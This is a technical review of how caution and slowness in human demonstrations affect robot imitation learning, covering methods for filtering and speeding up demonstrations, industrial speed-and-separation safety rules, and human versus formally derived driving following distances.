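Some hesitation looks wasteful but helps the operator find something out. AgiBot's team tested this by placing a block outside the robot's initial field of view. The robot had to pick it up with the hand nearer the block. Operators demonstrated the task in three ways, and the team tested each resulting policy 30 times.

| What the operator did | Robot chose the correct arm | Robot moved the block successfully |
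|---|---|---|
| Stood in the room and could see the block | 50% | 33% |
| Shared the robot's view, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot lean over and look before choosing | 100% | 60% |

The operators in the room always had a good reason to use one hand or the other, but the recordings did not contain it, so the policy could only guess, and a random guess would be right half the time. Restricting operators to the robot's camera did not help while they still knew in advance which arm to use. When they had to search for the block, the camera recorded what they found before they acted on it, and the policy chose the correct arm every time. The policy also moved the block successfully in 18 of 30 trials rather than 12, but this improvement is less certain because it could be luck.

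AgiBot's team recommends judging demonstrations by path efficiency, continuity and duration as well as success, which would catch the detours in its block-moving experiment. But leaning over to look also lengthens the path and takes time, so applying these criteria mechanically would reject the only demonstrations that taught the robot which arm to use. The team therefore advises designers to keep movements that gather information.

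A designer can check whether the camera records anything during a hesitation that the next action depends on. Suppose an operator pauses before reaching behind a glass to check for a second one. If the operator turns the robot's camera to look, the pause and the search belong in the training data, along with enough earlier images for the policy to use what the camera recorded. If the operator instead leans over to look directly, the camera records only the delay, and a robot that copied it would wait just as long and then reach in without checking for a second glass.

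Researchers could test whether a hesitation is useful by cutting it from some of the data and retraining the robot. If the robot's next choice gets worse, it was. But if the operator was pausing to check something that matters only once in a thousand reaches, cutting the pause could leave the success rate unchanged.

### Operators of mixed skill

Large datasets often mix operators who differ in ability, and designers have to decide whether to keep the weaker operators' demonstrations. In 2021, Mandlekar and colleagues compared 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator with 300 from six operators of mixed skill. In simulation, a policy trained by behaviour cloning fitted a square nut over a rod on 79% of attempts when it learned from the single expert, but on 53% when it learned from the larger mixed set. When the policy could also use its recent observations, the gap shrank to 84%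 against 78%.

They then divided the six operators into pairs, which they called better, okay and worse. Each pair supplied 100 demonstrations of the nut task.

| Training data | Behaviour cloning | Behaviour cloning with recent history |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 59% | 66% |
| Better and okay | 57% | 74% |
| Better and worse | 47% | 73% |
| Worse | 22% | 39% |

Adding demonstrations from the two least skilled operators to those from the two most skilled hurt the simple policy but helped the policy with a memory, almost as much as adding the okay pair's demonstrations did. The policy with a memory may have used recent movement to identify whose style a demonstration followed. So whether a weak operator's data are worth keeping depends on the policy being trained as well as on the operator.

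Learning methods did not solve the task reliably even when they had information about which demonstrations succeeded. One operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions, throwing a can outside the bin in the failures. Several methods received a signal for completing the task, but the best success rate among all the methods was 75%. Researchers have since moved to larger pretrained models, so this result is mostly of historical interest.

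Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, tried to define what makes demonstrations good for a learner. They argue that good data keep the trained robot in situations like those in the demonstrations, and they prove a limit on how far it can drift:

drift ≤ (1/*H*) × sum over steps *t* of (*H* − *t*) × mismatch at step *t*

Here *H* is the number of steps in the task, and the mismatch is how much the robot's choice of actions differs from the demonstrator's in the situations the robot reaches. In a task of 100 steps, a mismatch at step 10 counts nine times as much as one at step 90, because the robot has 90 steps left in which to go wrong instead of 10.

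Belkhale and colleagues recommend data with high action consistency, meaning that the demonstrator acts similarly in similar situations, because a learner can match such a demonstrator more easily. They still want some variety. In their simulations, random disturbances to the robot's motion often improved the policy, up to a point, because the demonstrations then included recoveries. Random variation in the demonstrator's own actions was less useful, and with little data it did substantial harm.

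Applied to Mandlekar and colleagues' operators, the measure gave an awkward result. These are the figures for the nut task, with Belkhale and colleagues' own trained policies:

| Operators | Success | Action variance | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single expert | 58% | 0.073 | 150 |
| Better | 36% | 0.062 | 190 |
| Okay | 12% | 0.099 | 250 |
| Worse | 2% | 0.061 | 350 |

The worst operators had the lowest variance, so a designer who selected for consistency would have chosen them first. Belkhale and colleagues had noticed these operators grasping different parts of the nut, and suspect that measuring variance one step at a time misses such differences in strategy. The length of the demonstrations predicted success much better than variance did.

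But demonstration length is a misleading proxy for data quality when operators slow down out of caution. If the mismatch is the same at every step, the upper bound on drift grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. An operator who takes twice as long because the object is fragile would therefore appear to provide data about half as good.

Ranking operators by consistency would sensibly favour the steadier operator A over operator B, but it wouldn't show whether A's 12 cm margin was necessary. An operator who always left 40 cm would rank even higher than A, whether or not the task needed that much room.

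### Whether a careful minority survives

Suppose ten operators move a robot past a glass. Eight keep about 7 cm away, and the other two keep about 12 cm away because they know that the glass is thin. Each operator's clearance has a standard deviation of 1 cm. The pooled clearances have a variance of 5 cm², which falls to 1 cm² if the designer drops the two careful operators. Dropping the other eight would reduce it just as much but would discard most of the data. A designer who wants consistency will therefore drop the two operators who knew that the glass was thin. Belkhale and colleagues raise a related worry, that their measure might select demonstrators from only a small range of institutions.

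Many methods reduce the influence of some demonstrations instead of deleting them. Sagheb and Losey show that several share one formula:

loss = − sum over recorded actions of *R*(*s*, *a*) × log π(*a* | *s*)

Training adjusts the policy π to make each recorded action *a* likely in its situation *s*, and the weight *R* sets how much that action counts. Ordinary behaviour cloning gives every action a weight of 1.

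ILEED, a method that Sagheb and Losey describe, weights demonstrators by their estimated skill in each situation. It treats consistent actions as a sign of skill and inconsistent ones as noise. The two careful demonstrators are as consistent as anyone else, so they could keep their weight if the method measures each person's consistency against their own record. If it compares them with a policy fitted to the whole group, it may rate them as unskilled. A designer who estimated skill from completion time would probably rate them lower because they are slow.

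When Sagheb and Losey tested a simplified version, the program did not know who had provided which demonstration, so it gave one score to each situation. Near the glass, where the ten operators disagree about how much care to take, that score would be low for everybody. The careful pair would not be at a disadvantage to the other eight, but the robot would learn least from all ten there.

Another method, BCND, treats unusual behaviour as noise. It trains a policy, weights each recorded action by its probability under that policy, and trains again. In the example, an ideal learner would first give the 7 cm pass a probability of 80%. This rises to 94% after one round of weighting and to over 98% after two, which leaves the careful pair with almost no influence. Sagheb and Losey point out that the method depends on most of the data being good, but here the majority had not noticed that the glass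 was thin.

Sagheb and Losey's method, Counter-BC, can shift recorded actions within a chosen radius, and it treats whatever doesn't fit a simple, shared explanation as noise. They tested it with 20 people who used a joystick to teach a robot arm air hockey. Each person practised for a few minutes and then recorded two minutes of play. When trained on between 10 and 160 seconds of the pooled data, robots using Counter-BC hit the puck more often on average than those using ordinary behaviour cloning or either weighting method. The goal in this task is obvious, though, whereas careful and hurried operators may have different goals.

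The careful pair's effect on the policy depends on the radius. For simplicity, this example treats the clearance itself as the action. With a radius of 3 cm, the majority might have meant anything from 4 to 10 cm and the careful pair anything from 9 to 15 cm. A policy that keeps 9.5 cm fits both ranges, so two people out of ten would move the robot 2.5 cm further from the glass than the majority did. With a radius of 2 cm, no single clearance suits both groups. Sagheb and Losey expect their method to settle on one behaviour when demonstrators differ like this, and the majority's seems more likely. With a radius of 6 cm, anything between 6 and 13 cm is compatible with all ten operators, and the designer has allowed too much error for the recordings to determine the clearance.

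Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, start from the idea that people often stop at a result that is good enough. A demonstration then shows what a person would accept, not what they would ideally want. The designer lists the features that count as costs, and the robot tries to beat each demonstration on every one of them by a margin. Its shortfall against one demonstration is

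sum over features *k* of max(0, α*ₖ* × (robot's cost − person's cost) + 1)

where 1/α*ₖ* is the margin required on that feature. If the shortfall is zero, the person should accept the robot's behaviour however they weigh the listed costs against each other, provided they care about nothing else.

Suppose the listed measures are time and closeness to the glass, with margins of 1 second and 1 cm. The two careful operators pass at 12 cm and take 10 seconds, while the eight quick ones pass at 7 cm and take 6. A robot that passes at 13 cm in 5 seconds has no shortfall against any of them. The careful operators set the standard for clearance and the quick ones set it for speed. If no robot can meet both standards, training has to compromise, and the eight quick operators will usually influence the result more than the two careful ones.

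This method does not identify excess caution. Even if 7 cm from the glass was enough, the robot aims for 13 cm, which is farther than in the most careful demonstration. But if the designer lists only time as a cost, the careful pair are so easy to beat that they stop influencing the policy, and the robot has no reason to keep any distance from the glass. The designer's choice of costs therefore determines, before training, which parts of a demonstration are treated as noise.

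Shah, Agadakos and colleagues allow for standards that change from one demonstration to the next, for example as a person gains skill or gets tired. If a tired operator becomes slow and clumsy, the robot can easily do better and then ignores those recordings. Recordings are harder to ignore if the operator starts leaving less clearance to save time. The robot can easily beat the clearance of a 4-second pass at 3 cm, but that pass sets a new target for speed.

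## What happens when slow demonstrations are sped up

Researchers can test whether a slow movement is necessary in much the same way as they test a hesitation, by changing the demonstrations and retraining the robot. If an operator takes ten seconds to carry a cup across a table, researchers can speed up that part of the recording. If the retrained robot succeeds as often as before, the task didn't need all ten seconds.

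A fall in success is harder to interpret. The operator may have been right to go slowly, but a faster robot can also fail for reasons that don't show this. Its motors may lag behind their commands, or the scene may change more from one camera image to the next than it did in training.

### Running a slow policy faster

The simplest approach is to leave the training unchanged and play the policy's actions back faster. In *ALOHA Lightning*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this with a puppeteering system, in which the operator moves one pair of arms and the robot's arms copy them. They compared it with their own system, in which the operator moves the robot's arms directly, using handles on the grippers.

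Seven volunteers with little or no experience of controlling robots remotely inserted a battery into a TV-style remote as quickly as they could, both by puppeteering the robot and by holding it directly. After three minutes of practice, each made ten timed attempts. Holding the robot directly cut the time by more than half and made people up to three times as fast. The task was the same, so most of the slowness when puppeteering came from the interface.

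The researchers then trained policies on demonstrations from each system. Each cell gives the success rate and the average time.

| Policy | Unstacking cups | Inserting a battery | Clearing a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppeteering, normal speed | 75%, 8.8 s | 55%, 17.9 s | 90%, 16.1 s |
| Puppeteering, commands sent twice as often | 65%, 5.5 s | 15%, 12.9 s | 85%, 9.3 s |
| Puppeteering, every other action skipped | 50%, 5.6 s | 30%, 10.3 s | 85%, 9.3 s |
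| Robot held directly | 90%, 4.0 s | 85%, 5.7 s | 100%, 6.8 s |

When the robot received commands twice as often, its motion jumped between one planned batch of actions and the next. When it skipped actions, it missed grasps and wavered above the battery instead of pushing it in.

The battery task can be done in much less than the 18 seconds or so that the two sped-up results alone would suggest. The policy trained on fast demonstrations finished in a third of that time and succeeded more often. The slow policy depended on the pace it had learned, which the task did not require. The comparison is imperfect because the fast policy also smoothed the joins between batches, but without smoothing it still inserted the battery on 75% of attempts in 5.3 seconds.

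Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *VOLT*, also found that speeding up the demonstrations before training worked better than skipping actions afterwards. But when they made whole demonstrations four times as fast, success fell sharply. The robot missed a cup it was supposed to grasp and knocked over another it was supposed to slide.

### Speeding up where actions vary

A designer who wants to speed up only part of a demonstration needs a rule for choosing the part. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) bases this choice on how much a policy's predicted actions vary. The reasoning is that people reach through open space in many different ways but move more consistently when they have to be precise.

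The method first trains an ordinary policy on the original demonstrations. For each recorded moment, it samples many actions from this policy and estimates their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are:

entropy = − sum over actions of probability × log(probability)

The entropy would be zero if a policy always chose the same one of four directions, and log 4, or about 1.4, if it chose all four equally often. The method groups neighbouring moments with low entropy into precise segments and treats the rest as casual. In most tasks, Guo and colleagues then made the precise segments twice as fast and the casual ones four times as fast, and trained a new policy on the sped-up demonstrations.

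They compared this with speeding up everything equally on two simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. These are the results for ACT, one of the two kinds of policy they tested:

| Training data | Passing a cube between arms | Inserting one block into another |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72%, 291 steps | 21%, 452 steps |
| Everything 2× | 80%, 167 steps | 27%, 242 steps |
| Everything 3× | 47%, 126 steps | 7%, 163 steps |
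| Precise parts 2×, the rest 4× | 81%, 121 steps | 30%, 151 steps |

Doubling the speed everywhere did not hurt the robot's performance, but tripling it everywhere hurt performance a lot. The robot could finish just as quickly without that loss if the precise parts stayed at double speed. The operators' slowness was therefore useful mostly in the precise parts, and even there about half of their time was unnecessary.

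Slowness can also cause failures. Guo and colleagues tested policies on a real robot that had to pick up and scan bags from a conveyor belt running at twice its usual speed. The policy trained on the original demonstrations succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts, while the one trained on accelerated demonstrations succeeded in 16.

The entropy rule picked out some careful movements that involved no new contact, such as withdrawing a gripper slowly so as not to knock over a plate. A simpler rule that protected only the moments around a new contact did worse. However, people can move consistently even when the task doesn't need precision. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues found that when the target never moved between demonstrations, the entropy rule labelled most of the task precise, because the operators kept repeating the same movement. The rule would also protect an unnecessary habit if everyone shared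 it.

The opposite error is more dangerous. In the earlier example of ten operators and a thin glass, the operators' disagreement about how much room to leave would raise the entropy near the glass, so the rule could speed the robot up there.

### Letting a model or a user choose the speed

Other methods use information that the movements alone do not contain. They differ in who decides where the robot should speed up and by how much.

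| Method | Who or what decides where | Who or what decides how much |
|---|---|---|
| DemoSpeedup | Variation in a policy's actions | Designer |
| VOLT | A model that watches the demonstration | Designer |
| RePace | A language model, for each short stretch | The same model, from 1×, 1.5× or 2× |
| TempoVLA | A user or a model, while the robot works | The same user or model |

VOLT gives a video of the whole demonstration to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, and prompts it to label the segments that need care. The advantage is clearest in a task where the robot carries a tower of loose blocks. A rule based on the complexity of the motion sped up the whole transfer because the path is almost straight, while DemoSpeedup switched between fast and slow. The tower fell apart with both methods. VOLT identified the risk of toppling and labelled the transfer as needing care.

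Across five tasks, VOLT sped up policies by a factor of about 2.1 on average, and up to 2.57, with similar success. In the block task, even the segments marked for care ran at twice the recorded speed. The operators were right to move more slowly when carrying the tower than when the gripper was empty, but they moved more slowly than necessary.

Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *RePace* that a single label can cover movements that need different levels of control. A gripper may travel straight towards a cup, then shift sideways to line up its fingers, and only the shift needs fine control. RePace divides each demonstration into windows of about 16 steps. For each window, it calculates how many steps a higher speed would save and how much movement would then occur between consecutive camera images. A language model uses these figures and a description of the scene to set a speed for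 every window.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks, and on a real arm stacking cups.

| Training data | LIBERO | Real cup stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97%, 151 steps | 23 of 32, 41.6 s |
| Everything sped up equally | 85%, 94 steps | 20 of 32, 26.8 s |
| DemoSpeedup | 82%, 97 steps | 17 of 32, 32.0 s |
| VOLT | 79%, 87 steps | 19 of 32, 31.4 s |
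| RePace | 92%, 96 steps | 22 of 32, 21.4 s |

DemoSpeedup and VOLT did worse here than in their original experiments, and no better than speeding everything up equally. The test was somewhat unfair to VOLT, because Lee and colleagues didn't have the example demonstrations that normally guide its labels. When Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues removed those examples in their own experiments, success at inserting a plug fell from 63% to 48%. LIBERO may also contain less wasted time than most recordings. *TempoVLA* (Jing, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes LIBERO's demonstrations as smooth and free of abrupt changes in speed.

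TempoVLA trains one policy on the same demonstrations at several speeds and lets a user request a speed in words. On LIBERO, the policy succeeded on about 97% of attempts at every speed from normal to 1.5 times normal, but on 89% at double speed. This result roughly matches what Lee and colleagues found with a different policy, and suggests that LIBERO's operators took up to about 50% longer than necessary.

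In a separate test with a wider range of speeds, success fell to 34% at a commanded speed of four times normal. The arm couldn't keep up with its commands, so even the successful runs were only about 1.6 times as fast as normal. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how much care the tasks needed. Success also fell, to 76%, at a quarter of normal speed, because the robot hesitated around objects without making progress.

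Jing and colleagues also let GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, choose the speed of a real arm as it worked. They told it to default to 1.5× and to prefer the faster option when unsure, but it mostly chose normal speed or 1.25×. Compared with running at a fixed normal speed, the robot was 1.21 times as fast and succeeded on 96% of attempts instead of 88%. With 50 attempts for each method, the difference in success could be luck.

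A designer who writes such instructions decides which kinds of caution to preserve. RePace's instructions allow the model to slow down for alignment, placement, insertion or a tight gap, and tell it to choose double speed otherwise. Holding an object is not a sufficient reason to slow down, so a model that followed the instructions literally would double the speed of a full glass crossing open space, however carefully the operator had carried it. But anyone can read the instructions and object to them, which is harder with a rule based on entropy.

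### Borrowing the pace of faster people

A designer can look at how fast other people make the same movement instead of judging which parts of a demonstration need to be slow. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this in four steps.

1. They separate the path from its timing. The program measures progress by how far the gripper has moved, turned, opened or closed, so a pause adds nothing to the path.
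2. They train a model to predict how fast people move along each 2 cm of a path, given its shape, the task and images from a camera on the wrist. The training data include slow demonstrations by remote control and faster ones in which people moved a gripper by hand. The model predicts a range of speeds, because people differ.
3. They ask the model how fast the quicker group would follow a slow operator's path, and choose a point in the predicted range. The median is the middle of the range. The 0.95 quantile is a speed that only 5% of the predictions exceed.
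4. They rebuild the clock by adding up the time that each piece of the path takes at the chosen speed.

Suppose an operator takes 4 seconds to move a gripper 10 cm towards a cup, including a 2-second pause. The path has five 2 cm pieces, and the model predicts a speed of 10 cm per second for the first three and 4 cm per second for the two nearest the cup. The first three then take 0.2 seconds each and the last two take 0.5 seconds each, so the new version lasts 1.6 seconds. The operator's pause disappears, but if the quicker operators also tend to pause near the cup, the model has learned a lower speed there.

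The researchers tested this on stacking three cups, using 412 demonstrations made with a handheld gripper. They trained a model on the pace of the shortest quarter of the demonstrations, then retimed all 412 to that pace. The policy trained on the original timing took 6.02 seconds on average and succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts. The retimed policy, running at the 0.95 quantile, took 3.50 seconds and also succeeded in 29 of 30. A policy trained only on the fastest quarter succeeded in 9 of 30, and its successes took 7.14 seconds.

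The slower demonstrations therefore contained something the robot needed. Retiming changed their pace but kept their paths, while selecting the fastest quarter left only 98 examples for training the policy. Deleting slow recordings to remove excess caution may reduce the robot's skill more than its caution.

Selecting fast recordings didn't reliably make the robot fast either. In DROID, a large collection of remote-control demonstrations, Moon and colleagues took the fastest 16,609 of 74,546 recordings, which were 1.5 times as fast as the whole collection. In simulation, the policy trained on them was only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on everything. One possible reason is that many of the fast recordings show easier tasks, so they contain little evidence of how to do a given task more quickly.

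The speed model also gives some idea of how much slowing near an object comes from the task. Within 2 to 4 cm of a grasp or release, remote operators moved at 45% of their open-space speed, while people with handheld grippers moved at 67%. Both groups slowed down, so the task probably requires some care. The additional slowing by remote operators probably came from their equipment, though the two groups also did different tasks. When the model retimed DROID recordings to the handheld pace, it sped them up 1.57 times near grasps and releases and 1.28 times in open space. DemoSpeedup and VOLT tend to speed up motion in open space more than motion near a grasp, because they treat slowness around a grasp as a sign that precision is needed.

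However, people holding a gripper can feel contact through it, so their pace may be too fast for a robot that has no sense of touch. The success rate at any pace also depends on the robot's controller. With a standard controller, the policy trained on the original timing folded a towel in 4 of 30 attempts. With a controller that planned within the motors' limits, the same policy succeeded in 29, so most of the earlier failures were due to the controller rather than the demonstrations.

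### What success rates leave out

These experiments mainly measure task success, time and smoothness. They seldom measure contact force or near misses, and the robots work without people moving around them, so a robot can pass with a much smaller safety margin than it had before the speedup.

In one of Lee and colleagues' real tasks, the arm moved a piece of chicken from a pan to a plate with a cup in the way, but success required only that the chicken end up on the plate.

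Thirty attempts are also too few to reveal rare accidents. If speeding up a robot raised its chance of breaking a cup from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, 30 attempts would still have a 74% chance of showing no breakages. Accidents could also be worse, because an arm moving 1.72 times as fast, the ratio in the cup-stacking test, has about three times the kinetic energy.

Retiming leaves the path unchanged, so it preserves any unnecessary distance the operator kept from an obstacle. But the same distance gives less protection at a higher speed. An arm that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared travels 4 cm before stopping if it is moving at 20 cm per second, and 12 cm if it is moving at 40 cm per second. If a hand appeared 12 cm in front of the arm, it would stop with 8 cm to spare at the lower speed and just reach the hand at the higher speed.

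In these tests, an operator who moved slowly in case somebody reached in would therefore seem to have been slow for no reason. Moon and colleagues ran their robot in a controlled laboratory and say that using such policies near people would require more safety validation.

### The distance a robot must keep from people

Factories already have a written rule for this situation in ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for industrial robot installations, published in February 2025 (International Organization for Standardization, 2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains that the rule's formula came from an older technical specification and is now in an annex that forms part of the standard's requirements.

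Under this rule, known as speed and separation monitoring, a robot must stop before a person can reach it. The protective distance is

*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) defines these terms and gives figures for a small arm. The arm moves towards a person at up to 0.3 metres per second, reacts in 0.08 seconds and brakes to a stop in another 0.15 seconds. This example assumes steady braking and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed set by a related standard according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). The last column shows the same arm at twice the speed, with the same deceleration.

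| Term | Meaning | At 0.3 m/s | At 0.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 36.8 cm | 60.8 cm |
| *S*ᵣ | How far the robot moves before it begins to brake | 2.4 cm | 4.8 cm |
| *S*ₛ | How far the robot moves while braking | 2.3 cm | 9.0 cm |
| *C* | How far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it | 8.0 cm | 8.0 cm |
| *Z*_d | Uncertainty about the person's position | 2.0 cm | 2.0 cm |
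| *Z*ᵣ | Uncertainty about the robot's position | 2.0 cm | 2.0 cm |
| *S*ₚ | Protective distance | 53.5 cm | 86.6 cm |

Doubling the robot's speed adds 33 cm, mostly because the robot takes longer to stop and the person can walk further in the meantime.

The distance depends on the speed, brakes and sensors of the machine that will act, not on how the demonstrators behaved. The slower arm must keep 53.5 cm away while it is moving even if they worked 20 cm from a colleague, and it may come closer than 2 metres even if they always kept that far away. The distance is therefore a required margin in the sense used here, at least for people, but the rule does not protect objects such as a vase.

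Choosing the inputs still requires some judgement. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumed that people would approach at only 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small. That assumption reduces the protective distance for the slower arm to about 35 cm.

Robots in working installations usually slow down before they have to stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed when both are clear, slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective field. If the protective field ended at 0.9 metres and the warning field at 1.9, the robot would run at half speed when someone stood 1.4 metres away.

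A faster policy may save less time around people than in an empty laboratory. The robot needs a larger protective field when it moves faster, so people walking past will interrupt it more often.

Engineers can also build the rule into the controller. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a controller that predicts how close the person and the robot would get before the robot could stop, and limits the robot's motion accordingly. Such a controller could override an unsafe speed commanded by a learned policy, whether that speed came from a hurried operator, a retiming program or another source.

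The calculation is harder for a walking robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, so engineers have to use the worst time they measure. A humanoid can also walk towards the person, which adds its speed to theirs.

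## Human driving margins in datasets, simulators and surveys

Drivers choose their distance from other cars by feel, whereas factory engineers calculate how far a robot must stay from people. Some drivers leave more room than they need and many leave too little, and a car trained on recordings of their driving can copy either error.

### How much following distances vary

Besides headway, researchers measure time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed. If two cars travel at 20 metres per second with 20 metres between them, the headway is 1 second, but there is no time to collision because the gap isn't closing. If the car ahead is travelling at 15 metres per second and the gap is still 20 metres, the time to collision is 4 seconds. A tailgater can therefore look safe by this measure until the car ahead brakes.

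In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 63 people drive on a simulated motorway using a virtual-reality headset. Each made up to four drives of about 8 minutes, with a different share of automated trucks in the traffic each time. Differences between drivers accounted for 52–77% of the variance in the study's main measures, and most of the rest was variation within the same person's driving.

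With the fewest trucks, people spent 28.5% of their following time less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, compared with 18.1% with the most trucks. The drop came from people keeping longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars and spending more time behind trucks (48%, up from 8%), rather than from becoming more careful in general. A designer who compared the two sets of recordings without checking which vehicle was in front would mistake the change in traffic for a change in caution. Earlier road studies that Chen and colleagues review found the opposite, with people following trucks and vans more closely than cars, so the direction of the effect may not carry over to real roads.

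Simulators have other limits. People wearing headsets tend to see distances as about three-quarters of their simulated length, so someone who wanted a 30-metre gap might keep 40. The participants were mostly students, and 51 of the 63 were under 30, so we can learn little about the effect of age from them. People may also tire or get used to the simulator. Chen and colleagues randomised the order of the drives for this reason, which protects the comparison from fatigue but does not show how much fatigue affected the driving.

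Alcohol research also points to stable differences between people. *Understanding driver behaviour after consuming conventional wines with different sulphite contents* reports that differences between drivers accounted for about 61% of the variation in minimum headway that the wine and the driver's gender did not explain.

Some of the variation in a single driver's margins comes from attention. In *Mobile Phone Use in a Car-Following Situation*, 53 drivers in a simulator left longer headways when they were texting by hand or by voice, and their headways varied over a much wider range. *Task-Difficulty Homeostasis in Car Following Models* describes an experiment in which drivers controlled how long they went without seeing the road. Average headway rose by roughly one second for each extra second in the average blind period, and blind-period length explained 84% of the variance in average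 headway.

A car whose cameras watch the road continuously doesn't need the extra distance that a texting driver leaves, but in a recording from outside the car, that driver can look careful.

The shape of the headway distribution also affects what a policy learns. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) fits naturalistic headways with an ex-Gaussian distribution, which adds an exponential delay to a bell curve. This gives a long tail of large headways, which grows with speed. For example, a bell curve with a mean of 1.2 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.3, plus an exponential delay averaging 0.6, gives a mean headway of 1.8 seconds. In that case, 59% of headways are shorter than the mean and 6% are below 1 second. A policy that learns the mean would therefore be more cautious than most of the driving it copied, while one that samples from the distribution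 would tailgate 6% of the time.

The average gap depends on where the driving was recorded. *FollowNet*, a benchmark that combines several driving datasets, found that each dataset had its own pattern of speeds and gaps, related to its location and the kind of driving. A designer who uses the average gap as a specification is therefore partly adopting the driving patterns of the place where the data was recorded.

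### A distance based on the car's own abilities

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, offer an alternative to copying people. Their model, responsibility-sensitive safety, calculates the gap a car needs to avoid hitting the car ahead in a specified worst case. The car ahead brakes hard without warning. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes less hard than the car ahead. The minimum distance is

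*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*ᵣ) − *v*_f² / (2*b*_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes by at least *b*ᵣ, and the front car by at most *b*_f.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, *a* is 2 metres per second squared, *b*ᵣ is 4 and *b*_f is 8.

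| Part of the distance | 1-second response | 0.2-second response |
|---|---|---|
| Travelled at the original speed before braking | 20.0 m | 4.0 m |
| Added by accelerating before braking | 1.0 m | 0.04 m |
| Travelled by the rear car while braking | 60.5 m | 52.0 m |
| Travelled by the front car while braking | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| Minimum gap | 56.5 m | 31.1 m |

These gaps correspond to headways of about 2.8 and 1.6 seconds. Even a car that responded instantly would need a gap of 25 metres, because the formula assumes it brakes only half as hard as the car ahead.

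If the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has to start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. The proof works because the gap has to become unsafe before the cars can collide, and at that moment it is still just long enough for the rear car to stop safely. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the model's safe distances.

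The guarantee depends on the chosen values. If the car ahead could stop instantly, a car with a 1-second response would need 81.5 metres. If a self-driving car responded in 0.2 seconds and could count on braking at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, it would need 13.7 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, and that they could differ for robots and people.

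The formula gives a rough sense of how drivers leave too little or too much distance. At 20 metres per second, a headway of 1.5 seconds is 30 metres. An attentive driver who responds in 1 second and brakes as hard as the car ahead needs about 26 metres, so 30 is enough. A driver who brakes more gently, at 4 metres per second squared, needs 56.5 metres. If the hard-braking driver takes 2 seconds to respond because of a phone, the required gap rises to 55 metres. People who spend a quarter of their following time closer than 1.5 seconds are therefore relying on their own alertness, or on the car ahead not braking hard. Someone who always keeps 4 seconds, or 80 metres, leaves 23.5 metres more than the formula requires even with gentle braking.

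### When a person is following the machine

The shorter gap keeps a self-driving car that reacts quickly from hitting the car ahead, but it gives less protection to the person driving behind. Suppose that person follows 20 metres behind the self-driving car at 20 metres per second and takes 1.5 seconds to react to its brake lights. The car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The self-driving car responds after 0.2 seconds, without accelerating first, and brakes only as hard as it must to avoid hitting the car ahead.

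| Machine's gap to the car ahead | Machine has to brake at | Person behind has to brake at |
|---|---|---|
| 31.1 m | 3.8 m/s² | 4.8 m/s² |
| 56.5 m | 2.6 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |

The longer gap lets the machine slow down more gently, which gives the human driver behind, who reacts more slowly, time to respond. Most of the extra distance is unnecessary for avoiding a collision with the car ahead, but it may be needed to protect the person behind.

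Responsibility-sensitive safety generally makes the rear driver responsible for keeping a safe distance, so its formula for an automated car's following distance does not account for the car behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that requiring a car to speed up when another approaches from behind could conflict with its duty to brake for the car ahead. But an automated car can leave extra room in advance without creating that conflict.

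People may also drive differently around automated cars. *MetaFollower* (2024) summarises an analysis of data from Waymo, a self-driving car company, which found that people followed automated cars at shorter headways than they followed human-driven cars. They had longer times to collision and drove less erratically, perhaps because the automated cars changed speed more smoothly. The shorter headway isn't necessarily dangerous, but it leaves less room if the automated car brakes hard.

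*Better traffic simulation will improve safety assessment of self-driving vehicles* (2023), from the Swedish transport research institute VTI, raises the possibility that people would copy automated cars that leave short gaps. Chen and colleagues cite simulator studies in which drivers shortened their headways beside closely spaced automated vehicles. A driver who copied the automated car's 31.1-metre gap but needed a full second to respond would be 25.4 metres short of the formula's minimum.

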